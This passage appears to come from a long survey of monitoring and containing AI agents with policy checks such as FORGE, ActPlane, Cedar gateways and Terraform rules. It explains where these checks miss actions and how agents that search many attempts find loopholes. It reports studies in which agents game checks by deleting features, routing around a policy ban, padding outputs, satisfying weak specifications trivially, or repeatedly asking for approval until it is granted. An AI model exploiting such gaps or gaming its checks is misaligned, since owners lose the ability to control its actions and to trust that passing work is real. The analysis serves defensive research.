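The first line defines an edit as covered if a successful scan came after it and depended on it. The second denies a push if any recent edit is not covered. The agent cannot meet the requirement by scanning first and editing afterwards, because the scan would not depend on the later edit. A rule that checks each request on its own could not express this, because the push command may be the same whether the scan came before or after the edit.

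In a demonstration, a user asks the agent to add a search function to a small web service. The agent writes code that would let visitors insert their own commands into a database query. The ordinary tests pass because none checks for this weakness, and the agent tries to push the code. FORGE blocks the push and prompts the agent to run a security scan, which finds the fault. The agent rewrites the query, passes this scan and another for leaked passwords and keys, and pushes the code. A further rule blocks new edits once more than 1,000 lines are unscanned, so that scans catch faults sooner.

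This is a worked example, without repeated trials. The measured results come from other policies.

| What was measured | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions that got an agent to email out secret plans | 5 of 5 trials | 0 of 5 trials |
| Unapproved queries to a drug database, over 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Airline tasks completed, average of three models | 74.7% | 81.5% |
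| Retail tasks completed, average of three models | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Attacks that succeeded in AgentDojo | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary tasks completed in AgentDojo | 83.7% | 62.5% |

On the airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one action, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other airline tasks, it stayed at 84.8%. The airline and retail agents had the written policy in their prompts with and without FORGE, so the gain comes from enforcing the policy. The checks typically took less than a millisecond.

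AgentDojo is a benchmark in which planted text tries to redirect an agent from its user's task. The figures in the table are for a policy that traces where an action came from, including whether the user asked for it and who supplied the destination. FORGE also ran a stricter policy that blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content. Under that policy, 0.6% of the attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 33.2% of its ordinary tasks. As Schneider's analysis would suggest, a monitor can control information flow only by enforcing a broader restriction, and how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete depends on how much broader that restriction is.

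Like the results for Reddy and colleagues' gates, these results are better evidence about mistakes than about containment, because no experiment let an agent search for permitted steps to a forbidden outcome. These results also provide evidence about fixed attack texts.

### What a rule about history depends on

FORGE guarantees that a denied action never happens if every relevant action passes through the monitor, as in premise 1, and the recorded events and dependencies are accurate. A false dependency in the record may make the rules block harmless work, and a missing one may make them permit an action they should deny. The rules cannot apply to actions that are not recorded.

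Even with a complete record, a rule can rely on the wrong event. In SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, from the project that publishes FORGE's code, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy reservation that does not qualify for cancellation, and also has a business-class reservation that does. A model translated the airline's policy into Datalog ten times. In nine of the translations, the rule looked for a business-class reservation anywhere in the agent's history without checking that it was the one to be cancelled, so it allowed the agent to cancel the basic economy reservation. A hand-tuned set of rules got this task right in all five runs. *Soteria* guards against a related error by requiring the reservation number in a cancellation to match one the agent has already looked up.

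If a rule requires an event, such as an approval, that event must also be hard for the agent to obtain when it isn't warranted. In the drug-database experiment, agents needed a supervisor's approval for each session. When FORGE blocked an unapproved query, it returned an instruction to keep calling the approval tool until approval was granted. The instruction was included to test whether agents could recover from a refusal, and they did. The rule ensured that an approval came before each query, but an approval that an agent can get by asking repeatedly gives the owner little protection.

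Finally, somebody has to list what the rules should forbid in terms the monitor can recognise. Schneider warned that a policy against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send a message, some of which may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. FORGE's scan rule identifies a push from the text of the agent's command, so it misses any way of publishing code that the text doesn't reveal.

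Replaying old conversations can miss such gaps. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a gate for the airline benchmark omitted the policy's ban on paying for flight changes with travel certificates, but still gave the same verdicts as a reference set on all the benchmark's existing conversations.

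## Where the running system differs from what the check sees

A rule can cover every case its owner cares about and still fail if the engine applies it to wrong information. A policy engine checks a description of the reports bucket, such as a Terraform plan, a list of settings or the arguments of a tool call, rather than the bucket itself, and that description can be out of date or false. A semantic gap is a difference between the system as the policy or checker models it and the system as it runs.

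In the containment argument's notation, a gap exists wherever the real outcome *w*(*s*) differs from the predicted outcome *m*(*s*), but it breaks containment only if *w*(*s*) is in the forbidden set *B* and *m*(*s*) is not. When the check wrongly predicts harm, the owner loses some useful work but containment holds. Proofs about a configuration apply to the model, not the running system, so they cannot reveal a gap in either direction.

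### Values that do not exist yet

Suppose the company moves its lobby display to a new cloud server and writes an access policy that lets the server's address read the reports. One Terraform plan covers both changes. Amazon assigns the address only when it creates the server, so the plan lists the address as "known after apply". Terraform cannot write the policy's text without the address, so the plan leaves the whole policy blank.

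A rule about that policy now has nothing to inspect. In Rego, comparing a missing value with anything gives "undefined", and a deny rule with an undefined condition does not fire. The rule against `public-read` would therefore pass a plan in which the access level is still unknown, a case its author probably never considered. A rule that passes a plan only if the value is `private` would refuse it, because a missing value does not match.

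Terraform records in a separate part of the plan which values are unknown, so the author can make the refusal explicit:

```
deny contains msg if {
  some rc in input.plan.resource_changes
  rc.type == "aws_s3_bucket_acl"
  rc.change.after_unknown.acl
  msg := "the bucket's access level is not known yet"
}
```

This closes the gap for one setting but blocks some deployments. Unknown values are normal when a plan creates things that depend on each other, and most such plans are harmless. The company can split the deployment in two, creating the server first and the access policy once the address exists, which preserves the guarantee but takes an extra run.

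The check could also trace the missing address back to the server in the Terraform files and infer that it will belong to the company. The accuracy of that inference depends on the check's model of how Amazon assigns addresses. HashiCorp's newer framework avoids the inference by checking again after the apply stage, but by then a stranger may have had access to the reports for a few minutes.

### A check that needed the bucket's permission

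Once a bucket exists, all its settings have values, and a checker with permission can read them from the live system. AWS Trusted Advisor, which examines a customer's account and recommends improvements, includes a free check for buckets that are open to the public. The check requests each bucket's settings from the storage service, but the bucket's own access policy can block the request.

In 2025, researchers at Fog Security found that AWS Trusted Advisor raised no alarm about a public S3 bucket if the bucket's policy denied the service the information it needed to detect public access. According to SecurityWeek's *AWS Trusted Advisor Tricked Into Showing Unprotected S3 Buckets as Secure*, AWS acknowledged that the service had wrongly listed such buckets as ignored and might have displayed the wrong status for them. An outsider would have needed access to the customer's account to create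 this combination of settings, but Help Net Security's *AWS Trusted Advisor flaw allowed public S3 buckets to go unflagged* notes that a legitimate user could also create it by accident.

The check was supposed to establish that a bucket was not public, but it established only that it had found no public setting. That is a much weaker result when the check could not read the bucket's settings.

Fog Security reported the problem in early May. AWS released an incomplete fix later that month and a full one in late June. It told SecurityWeek that customers should now expect a "Warn" status when a bucket's policy blocks the check. The criteria listed in the China-region version of AWS's *Security* are stricter. A bucket gets a red rating, the most serious, if Trusted Advisor lacks permission to check its policy or cannot evaluate it for some other reason.

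AWS had already dealt with a similar fault in GuardDuty, a service that looks for signs of attack. According to AWS's *Reported GuardDuty Finding Issue* (2023), GuardDuty gave no alert if a single policy change both made a bucket public and stopped all callers, including GuardDuty, from reading one of the bucket's protection settings. AWS had publicly documented this limitation, and it changed the behaviour in April 2023 after a researcher recommended it. The Trusted Advisor case two years later suggests that AWS had not applied the lesson to all its bucket checks.

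Treating missing information as a problem produces some false alarms. A team may have good reasons to restrict who can read a bucket's settings, and its bucket will now get a warning even if no stranger can read the files. A public bucket also stays public until somebody acts on the warning. Fog Security's founder, Jason Kao, worried that some customers had not heard about the fault. AWS had notified customers by email, but Kao's test account received nothing.

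AWS and Fog Security both recommend a setting called Block Public Access, which overrides access lists and policies that would make a bucket public. The storage service enforces it, so the protection does not depend on a separate checker reading the settings correctly. It is on by default for new buckets. Companies turn it off for buckets that serve public content, such as website images, and for those buckets they depend on a checker again.

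### Changes after the check

A correct verdict can also go out of date. After Terraform has created the reports bucket, an engineer may change its settings in AWS's web console during an outage, and the Terraform files will still describe a private bucket. Engineers call this configuration drift. The plan check does not catch the change because nobody has submitted a new version of the files.

Terraform normally detects drift the next time somebody runs a plan, because planning starts by comparing the state file with the live resources. A company can schedule these comparisons, but if they run every night, a bucket that somebody opens in the morning may stay open all day. More frequent comparisons shorten the exposure without eliminating it. The comparisons also cover only the resources in the state file, so they miss a bucket that someone created by hand.

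To prevent drift, the company has to withdraw permission to change live settings except through Terraform. That slows down the engineer in the outage, so companies often keep an emergency account that can still make direct changes. An agent with its own credentials for changing the bucket can make direct changes without that account, and the plan check covers only the changes it submits through Terraform.

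The effect of an approved file can also change when nobody has edited the file or the live settings. For example, in GitHub Actions, a service for building, testing and deploying code, a workflow file lists steps for GitHub to run. Many steps are ready-made programs, called actions, that other people publish. A workflow often refers to an action by its name and a version tag, such as `v4`. The action's maintainer can later move that tag to different code, which the unchanged workflow will then run.

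A reviewer who approves a workflow that refers to an action by tag is in effect approving whatever code the tag points to when the workflow runs. In a security roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that changes to a compromised action can immediately reach every workflow that refers to it. The roadmap lists several recent attacks on automated build systems, including one on tj-actions/changed-files, a popular action.

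A workflow can instead refer to an action by its commit hash, a fingerprint that changes if the code does. GitHub (2025) gave administrators a way to require this in August 2025. When they do, any workflow that uses an action without a full hash fails. But somebody has to approve a new hash for every update, including security fixes, which GitHub concedes is hard to manage at scale.

A pinned action may call a second action by tag, and the reviewer may not notice. GitHub's roadmap therefore includes a list of hashes in the workflow file that covers these nested actions too. If an action's code didn't match its hash, the run would stop before any job started.

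### A list of names and the code that runs

Pinning fixes which code a name refers to, but a workflow can also run code that the policy does not identify by name. GitHub lets administrators restrict workflows to a list of approved actions. They usually intend to keep unapproved third-party actions from running in the company's builds, but the written rule covers only certain references in the workflow file.

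William Woodruff, a security engineer, pointed out this difference in a June 2025 blog post. A workflow can run ordinary commands as well as published actions, and those commands can put other code on the runner. GitHub's policy does not apply to an action already on the runner's disk, even if it forbids the same action under its published name.

Some engineers replied that this was obvious and harmless. Anyone who can edit a workflow can already make it run arbitrary code, so they saw the list as a reminder of company policy. A developer who works around it is disobeying the employer, they argued, and no GitHub setting can prevent that. Woodruff answered that large organisations also use the list to track what they depend on. If an action turns out to be malicious, they need to find every place that uses it, and a workaround leaves the action in use but missing from their records. Woodruff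 considered an ineffective policy worse than none because it makes people feel secure.

The critics' argument is reasonable for human developers, who mostly know what the reminder means and can ask for an exception. It is much weaker for an agent that tries another way to make the build succeed. A company that wants to contain such an agent needs a list that the agent cannot get around.

GitHub does not treat Woodruff's observation as a vulnerability. Its bug-bounty rules, which determine which security reports earn a payment, describe a workflow job as "a single trust domain". Any step that can run code can already read the secrets GitHub passed to that job and influence its later steps. To qualify, a report must show that the boundary around the job failed, for example by giving access to another repository. According to GitHub's documentation, the policies also never restrict local actions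 on the runner.

In June 2026, GitHub announced rules that it evaluates before a workflow starts (*Workflow execution protections*, GitHub, 2026). Administrators can specify who may trigger workflows and which events may do so, so a company can let an agent contribute code without letting it run the build. The rules block some attacks by unauthorised people, but they do not restrict what the code can do after an authorised person or agent has started the workflow.

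A firewall on GitHub's roadmap would come closer to enforcing the intended rule. It would sit outside the runner's virtual machine, where even code with full control of the runner could not alter it, and it would block connections to any destination the company had not approved. This would keep out some unapproved code and make it harder to send secrets out. Companies would first have to find out which connections their builds need, and GitHub plans a monitoring mode for this. But a list of permitted domains could not block the huge number of unapproved actions hosted on GitHub without also blocking the source code that most builds fetch from there.

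### Facts that the agent supplies

A tool gateway checks the arguments of each call, and many of those arguments come from the language model. One of the Cedar rules that AWS gives as an example forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order. Its condition is:

```
context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now
```

The system provides the current time, but the model fills in the order date when it calls the tool. If an order is 200 days old and the model enters a date from last week, Cedar does the arithmetic correctly and the rule does not forbid the refund. This can happen without any intent to cheat, if the model misreads a record or believes what a customer told it.

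AWS argues that Cedar restricts such arguments to allowed values, so the gateway will reject an unexpected one. This works well if the argument determines what the tool does. Another rule in the same example permits refunds below $500. If the tool pays out the amount in the call, a model that enters $400 can cause a refund of only $400, even if it is wrong about the order. But a false date changes the gateway's decision without changing the order's age.

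Depending on the tool, the same argument can either determine what happens or only describe it. AWS's discount rule requires at least 50 items and excludes limited editions. If the tool creates an order from the items in the call, the rule limits what the customer gets. If the tool applies a discount to an existing order, the quantity and product types in the call are only the model's description of that order. The Cedar policy would be the same in both cases, so a reviewer cannot judge it without knowing how the tool works.

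The customer's status in the discount rule is more reliable because a login service signs the identity token that contains it, and any change to the token would invalidate the signature. But the token contains only what the login service had on record when it issued it. If a customer loses platinum status an hour later, the old token may still be valid. A login service is also unlikely to have the date of every order.

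For the refund rule, the company should get the date from its order records, as Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate relied on the booking record. The company has to build a lookup for each fact its rules need, and decide whether to refuse the call when the database does not respond. The model still supplies the order number, so the system must also make sure the refund applies to the order it looked up. If the agent can edit the order records, looking up the date gives little protection.

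### Actions that never reach the gateway

AWS's gateway hides from the agent any tool that the rules would always deny. AWS argues that the model cannot try to call a tool it does not know exists. This is a useful precaution if the agent has no other way to act. But the gateway governs only the calls that go through it, and a coding agent usually has a terminal, where it can run programs that do the same work as a hidden tool.

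Even a check on every terminal command can miss what those commands do. Suppose a project requires its tests to pass before anyone commits code (saves a change to the project's history). A check on tool calls can look for the command `git commit`. But if the agent runs a script it wrote earlier, the call may contain only the script's name. The script then starts the commit as a subprocess, which the check does not examine.

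*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by moving enforcement into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, whether the agent launched it directly or through several scripts. ActPlane attaches its checks to these operations with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. A privileged process loads the enforcement engine and the owner's rules before the agent starts. The agent can add stricter rules for itself but cannot weaken the owner's.

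In simplified form, the rule about tests is:

```
kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
```

This rule stops a commit unless the project's test program has already run and reported success. The full rule also requires the tests to have run after the latest edit. For rules about data, ActPlane attaches labels to programs, files and network connections. When a program reads a file of passwords, it gets a label, and the programs it then starts and the files it then writes get the same label. A rule can prevent anything with that label from connecting to an outside address.

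The engine can respond to a violation in three ways. `block` refuses an operation before it happens. `kill` ends the program afterwards, which may be too late if the program has already sent a secret. `notify` only informs the agent. To find out how much projects would use these responses, Zheng and colleagues studied the instructions that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. They identified 1,361 rules, and the kernel could enforce 607 (45%) of them. Many of the others concerned file contents, for which other tools are better suited. When a model translated the 607 rules for ActPlane, 66% of the resulting clauses used `notify`, which would not have prevented a violation.

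Zheng and colleagues then compared ActPlane with checks on tool calls. For each of 38 rules, a model wrote records of two work sessions that followed the rule and three that broke it. One violation happened in a direct tool call, one in a script and one through a file that looked harmless. The researchers had another model continue from each record for up to five steps to see whether it corrected a violation after the check responded.

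| Method | Violations resolved, out of 114 | Compliant sessions completed, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model judges each tool call | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns applied to each tool call | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 | 58 |

ActPlane's advantage was mainly on violations in scripts and harmless-looking files. The three methods that check tool calls resolved almost none of the violations in files. Without explanations for its refusals, ActPlane still detected 75% of the violations, but the agent usually failed to correct its work.

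For containment, detection matters more than whether the agent later corrects itself. ActPlane with explanations detected 77% of the violations, while the checks on tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. Rules that the model translated too narrowly caused misses, and rules that it translated too broadly caused 17 of the 18 failures on compliant sessions. After the model revised its rules once using the failed cases, detection rose to 95%. This result is encouraging for repairing known errors, but an agent searching for loopholes would not be limited to those cases.

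ActPlane has a modest effect on speed. With 32 rules, it added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent session and 6.5% to that of a demanding software build. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%.

In another test, agents attempted 361 office and personal-assistant tasks whose completion required something unsafe, such as leaking passwords or wiping a system's settings. Before the agent started each task, a model wrote rules for it from the task's description. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped it in 78 of those. The rules also fired in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without ActPlane, so some harmless operations would have triggered them.

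Some of the 28 failures involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane is not designed to detect. In others, the agent changed data inside a separate service, such as a database, through a route that ActPlane did not monitor. In those cases the model had written a suitable rule, but the engine never received the event that should have triggered it.

Kernel enforcement also lacks information that a tool gateway has. The kernel can detect that a program opened a connection, but not that the connection carried a refund for a particular order. A gateway receives the refund as a named action with arguments. An owner who needs to control both refunds and subprocesses must therefore maintain both kinds of check.

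ActPlane's rules about programs have a weakness similar to the one in GitHub's list of actions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule matching `git` by name does not cover another program that does the same thing. The kernel can still check that program's file and network operations, but the owner needs rules that connect those operations to the forbidden outcome.

Owners don't need to recognise individual actions if they isolate the whole machine, but the isolation has to be real. Suppose a company believes its test machine has no internet connection, but a misconfiguration has left one open. An agent tested on that machine can reach real outside systems, even though the testers chose their rules assuming it couldn't.

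## How an author that searches changes the result

An agent that submits thousands of variants is far more likely to hit a loophole than an engineer who submits a few.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Take all the configurations that an author might submit and that pass the check, and let *e* be the share of them that defeats the rule's purpose. For the company with the quarterly reports, *e* is the share of passing changes that would still let a stranger read a report. A single passing attempt avoids the loopholes with probability 1 − *e*. If the attempts are independent, *n* of them all avoid the loopholes with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one attempt hits a loophole is therefore

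1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

| Share *e* | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *e* is 0.1%, an engineer who changes the bucket fifty times has about one chance in twenty of hitting a loophole, while an agent that makes 5,000 attempts is almost certain to hit one. If the owner closes nine tenths of the loopholes, the agent needs only about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance.

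An agent can realistically make thousands of attempts when a machine checks them. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a theorem-proving system called Goedel-Prover generated up to 25,600 candidate proofs for its hardest problems. With that many attempts, even an *e* of 0.01% gives a 92% chance of hitting at least one loophole.

Containment requires the case in the bottom row. If *e* is exactly zero, more attempts make no difference. A proof that covers every request makes *e* zero within the proof's model.

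### Attempts that resemble one another

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that fails at a task tends to fail at it again in the same way. In Jouini's experiment with Terraform tasks, GPT-4o passed 83% of the tasks within two attempts and used all four attempts on 16%, so very few tasks took exactly three. *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation* (Palavalli and Santolucito, 2024) found that each round of error messages helped less than the one before, until further rounds achieved nothing. In *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to repair 50 faulty Terraform files. It fixed 17 at the first attempt and 28 more at the second, but only one of the remaining five at the third.

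Loopholes may cluster in the same way. Suppose that 1% of the passing configurations defeat the rule's purpose at one company in ten, and none do at the other nine. The average is 0.1%, for which the table gives a 63% chance of finding a loophole in 1,000 attempts. But 1,000 attempts at each company would find a loophole at only about one company in ten.

Dependence between attempts can also help the agent. An agent that learns from each refusal changes which configurations it tries, so its later attempts may be more likely to hit a loophole than its first.

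### Finding a loophole and keeping it

A loophole does harm only if the agent keeps it. If an agent stops at the first configuration that passes, the probability that it keeps a loophole is *e*, however many refusals came before. Extra attempts raise the risk if the agent continues after a pass and prefers the loophole, perhaps because it finishes the job sooner or earns a higher score. The risk also accumulates across tasks. A company that deploys the first passing configuration for each of 1,000 independent tasks again has a 63% chance of deploying at least one loophole.

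The difficulty of the honest solution matters as well. Let *g* be the chance that an attempt passes and respects the rule's purpose, and *h* the chance that it passes and defeats the purpose. Then

*e* = *h* / (*g* + *h*)

If *g* is 10% and *h* is 0.1%, about 1% of the passing attempts are loopholes. If the honest solution is harder, so that *g* falls to 0.01% while *h* stays the same, the share rises to 91%. When a task is impossible under the rule as intended, *g* is zero and anything that passes is a loophole. An owner who tightens a rule without closing its loopholes can therefore make *e* worse if the agent still has to finish the same task.

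Researchers call the result specification gaming, meeting the literal wording of an objective without achieving its purpose. They often call it reward hacking when the objective is a score. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gives its test agents a written policy that defines reward hacking as any approach that gets a passing score without a correct, general solution. Neither definition includes intent, so Claude Opus 4.5's route around the airline's ban on flight changes was specification gaming even if the model acted out of sympathy for the customer.

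### Clearing a violation by deleting the file

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how often coding agents satisfy a rule by removing the feature that breaks it. Wynter prepared 25 proposed changes to ten open-source projects. Each change added a small feature and contained one to three planted violations of the project's rules, such as code that stores data calling code that handles web pages. Three of Anthropic's models, from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to the large Claude Fable 5.1, worked on every change five times in each of three set-ups.

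In the first set-up, the agent reviewed the change without a checker and fixed the problems it found. In the second, CodeAssure, a commercial checker, reported where each violation was and what a repair should achieve. The third added a deletion check, which alerted the agent when it had removed a file that the change was meant to add. A separate program then determined whether the violations were gone and whether the new files still contained code.

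| Runs in which the agent removed the feature, out of 125 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| Checker without the deletion check | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| Checker with the deletion check | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Without the deletion check, the violations were gone in 86% to 100% of the runs, depending on the model. Those runs would have counted as successes if judged only by whether violations remained. But the agents cleared the violations and kept the new files in only 71% to 86% of the runs.

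The deletion check turned most removals into repairs. With it, 69% of Haiku's runs, 90% of Sonnet's and 93% of Fable's ended with code that compiled, followed the rules and kept the feature. This is encouraging for owners because one extra rule brought the written requirement much closer to the intended one.

The extra deletion check had gaps too, because it looked only for missing files. In 21 Python repairs across the whole study, the agent kept the file but deleted the routine that violated the policy, removing the functionality it provided. Eight of those repairs came from runs with the deletion check on. In another run, Haiku emptied a file instead of deleting it, and the check missed that too. Wynter suggests extending the check from files to functions, which would probably catch the cases already found.

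A checker can also make repairs less complete. One proposed change broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one. Without the checker, Haiku repaired all four in every run. With it, Haiku treated the list of findings as the whole task and repaired only the reported call in four runs out of five. The developers have since changed the checker to report all four.

The agents had at most two sessions to satisfy the checker, so the experiment involved little searching. It is evidence that agents often take a short route that meets the letter of an instruction, but weaker evidence that the checker caused this, because Fable made its 44 removals with no checker to satisfy. Fable also deleted the new feature in 5 of 25 runs on changes that contained no violation. The agents without a checker had different instructions, so the cleanest comparison is between the two set-ups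 that differ only in the deletion check.

Wynter's employer sells CodeAssure and has a commercial interest in the result. To limit bias, Wynter wrote the scoring rules before any agent ran, kept the scoring program separate from the checker and published the outcome of every run. Outsiders can recompute the statistics, but they cannot easily judge the repairs because the agents' transcripts and edits are available only under a confidentiality agreement.

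### When the check also marks the work

Chauhan's experiment is closer to cloud policy. Three models tried to repair 70 faulty Terraform and Kubernetes configuration files, each of which broke a different rule of a scanner called Checkov. A repair counted as verified if the file could still be read, the original finding was gone and the scanner reported no new kind of problem.

On the 50 Terraform files, the models produced verified repairs in 32% to 50% of cases with a single attempt, and in 68% to 92% when they received the scanner's results and could retry twice. The largest gain was on files that exposed something to the public, where the three models' combined rate rose from 17% to 94%.

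Some of these repairs were real. In one case, the scanner flagged an unencrypted disk, and the model removed the server's public address. This left the disk unencrypted, though it looks like a sensible security improvement. The scanner flagged the disk again, and the model encrypted it on the second attempt.

Checkov supplied the faulty files, the feedback and the verdict, so the rise shows that the models became better at satisfying Checkov. It does not show how many repairs satisfied the scanner without removing the weakness. The definition of a verified repair does not require the faulty resource to survive, so a deletion of the kind that Wynter counted could have passed as a fix. Chauhan recorded the size of each edit but did not let it affect the result. Chauhan's priorities for later work include a human review of whether repairs preserved the original intent. Chauhan also proposes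 using several scanners together. A scanner that gives the agent no feedback would be particularly useful, because the agent could not adjust its work to that scanner's gaps.

Jouini's results have the same limitation. Much of GPT-4o's rise from 84.4% to 93.0% came from reading which internal names the Rego rules required. Before it could read the rules, 14 tasks failed at the Rego stage. Once it could, 11 of them passed. The other three had faulty rules. Two contradicted themselves, so no configuration could have passed, and the third checked for a value in the wrong place.

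A resource's internal name in the Terraform files has no effect on who can reach it, so the higher pass rate is not evidence that the configurations served their purpose better or worse. It does show that a model that can read a rule can satisfy it even when the rule has nothing to do with how the infrastructure behaves. The written policy in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* forbids its agents to read checking scripts to work out the least they need to do to pass. Jouini's model had the rules in its prompt, so it did not have to look for them. Hiding the rules would make gaming harder, but it would also hurt honest agents, as the eleven tasks show.

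### Training against a flawed check

Training can have a larger effect than extra attempts at a fixed *e*, because it changes the agent after each verdict and makes configurations that pass more common in its later output. If a loophole passes more often than honest work, training can make the loophole the agent's usual answer.

Developers already train models in this way for infrastructure code. Chauhan describes TerraFormer, a system by Jana and colleagues that trains a model on examples and then rewards it based on the results of a verifier's checks on the Terraform it writes, including whether it complies with security policy. The trained model has 14 billion parameters and did better on correctness and compliance than models fifty times its size. Chauhan notes that TerraFormer's verification scores policy compliance but doesn't check whether a change makes something else worse. A compliance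 score would probably not reveal whether the model had learned to exploit gaps in the policies, though this does not mean that it had.

To tell the two apart, researchers need a true measure of quality alongside the flawed one. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting where they could calculate both. They wrote small access policies that allow or block a request according to ten facts about it, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. These facts have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which facts determined each decision.

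A language model with 4 billion parameters then had to explain the decisions. A perfect explanation named every fact that mattered and no others. The researchers trained copies of the model on the exact score and on several flawed scores, and measured the true quality of the explanations throughout.

One flawed check tested only whether the facts in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalise irrelevant facts, so an explanation that listed all ten facts always satisfied it. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight facts when only three had determined the decision. By the end of training it scored 0.940 on the flawed check, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Copies trained on the exact score reached 0.838 and 0.905, so the model could have learned to do the task properly.

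Another check tested only whether the explanation gave the right verdict, allow or block. The model got full marks almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 training steps taught it nothing, because a check that an agent already passes every time does little to change its behavior.

The researchers also deleted one rule from the checker's copy of a policy. This changed 10.1% of the 124,416 decisions, and no audit could have detected it without the correct policy for comparison. Yet the models trained with the outdated copy ended at 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as those trained on the exact score. The outdated checker often misscored explanations, but it nearly always ranked the better of two higher, and this form of training depends mostly on the ranking.

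A check's error rate is a poor guide to the damage it causes in training. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the direction of the errors mattered more. Checks that gave explanations too much credit did more harm than checks that gave too little, because a model that gets an undeserved reward for something easy learns to do more of it. Wrongly rejecting good work mostly wastes effort. Default deny likewise relies on wrongful refusals doing less harm than wrongful approvals.

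In the first experiments, the loss from the flawed check that rewarded padding was 0.218. Ten further runs with different software, models and settings all showed a smaller loss, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, and in three of them it was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

The models in this study explained decisions and did not try to get anything past a policy, so the finding that the missing rule did no harm offers little reassurance to an owner who needs containment. If the missing rule was a prohibition, the 10.1% are requests that the policy now wrongly allows. Even without training, an agent that tried combinations at random would find one about every ten attempts.

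### Specifications that ask for too little

Formal verification removes one source of error, because the verifier rejects invalid proofs. But it accepts anything that meets the specification, and the specification may require almost nothing.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the problem. Every program satisfies a vacuous specification, such as one that requires only that "true" be true. A weak specification excludes some wrong behaviour but not enough. The paper's example is a program that finds the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list, then 100 is an acceptable answer for a list whose largest number is 5. The real program never returns 100 for that list, and the verifier correctly proves that it meets the specification, but the proof doesn't show how much other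 behaviour the specification permits.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis by Max Tan, found such specifications among the tasks used to train its model to write Dafny programs. The reward program gave zero reward to any answer that altered the specification or switched off verification. Over about 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average reward on unseen tasks rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%.

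Tan then read the model's answers to five of the unseen tasks at each stage of training. Many had become short and repetitive. One specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program always returned zero. In other tasks, the specification contained a function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. These programs passed because the verifier checked only whether they met the specification. Tan calls this specification hacking.

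Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the gain came from weak specifications. Tan next used a language model to rate the tasks and kept 1,149 of 2,334, dropping those whose specifications were unfaithful, revealed too much or made the task trivial. During training on the remaining tasks, the average reward on unseen tasks peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. Part of the difference from the first experiment must come from the remaining tasks being harder, so the difference does not measure the effect of gaming either. A later version, with a larger model that could read the verifier's messages and try again, verified 31.1% of the unseen tasks.

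The tasks came from a public collection described in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). The collection's makers had already looked for this problem by using a language model to compare translated specifications with their originals. They inspected a random sample by hand and found a handful that allowed trivial solutions. Some had lost requirements in translation, and in others the human authors had left something out. The makers also screen every answer for known ways of bypassing the verifier, including some they discovered when models used them in their experiments. This screening does not catch trivial solutions to weak specifications, because those solutions do not bypass the verifier.

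Huang and colleagues offer a partial remedy when a model writes the specification for an existing program. They run the program on sample inputs, make the outputs wrong, and measure the share of wrong answers the specification rejects. In their example of finding the largest number, a weak specification rejects one wrong answer out of four and a better one rejects three. They used this share as a reward to train models to write specifications that excluded more wrong behaviour.

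A policy owner can do something similar by collecting configurations that the rules must reject and testing every new version of the rules on them. The method has two limits. It covers only the wrong answers that a person or model included. And Huang and colleagues measure a specification against the program as written, so a specification that perfectly describes a faulty program gets a perfect score.

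Loops that repair infrastructure code can include a related safeguard. In *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, the system writes a structured plan of the resources and their connections, generates Terraform from it, and then translates the Terraform back to check that it still matches the plan. This comparison gives less protection when the system responds to a failed policy check by editing the plan itself, which the design also allows.

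### Search against written rules

The study closest to an agent searching a rulebook for loopholes concerns laws and regulations. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems in fields such as finance and healthcare. They based each of 32 systems on a real regulation in which people had found loopholes and lawmakers or regulators had then closed them. They removed those fixes and tested whether a model would find the same loopholes.

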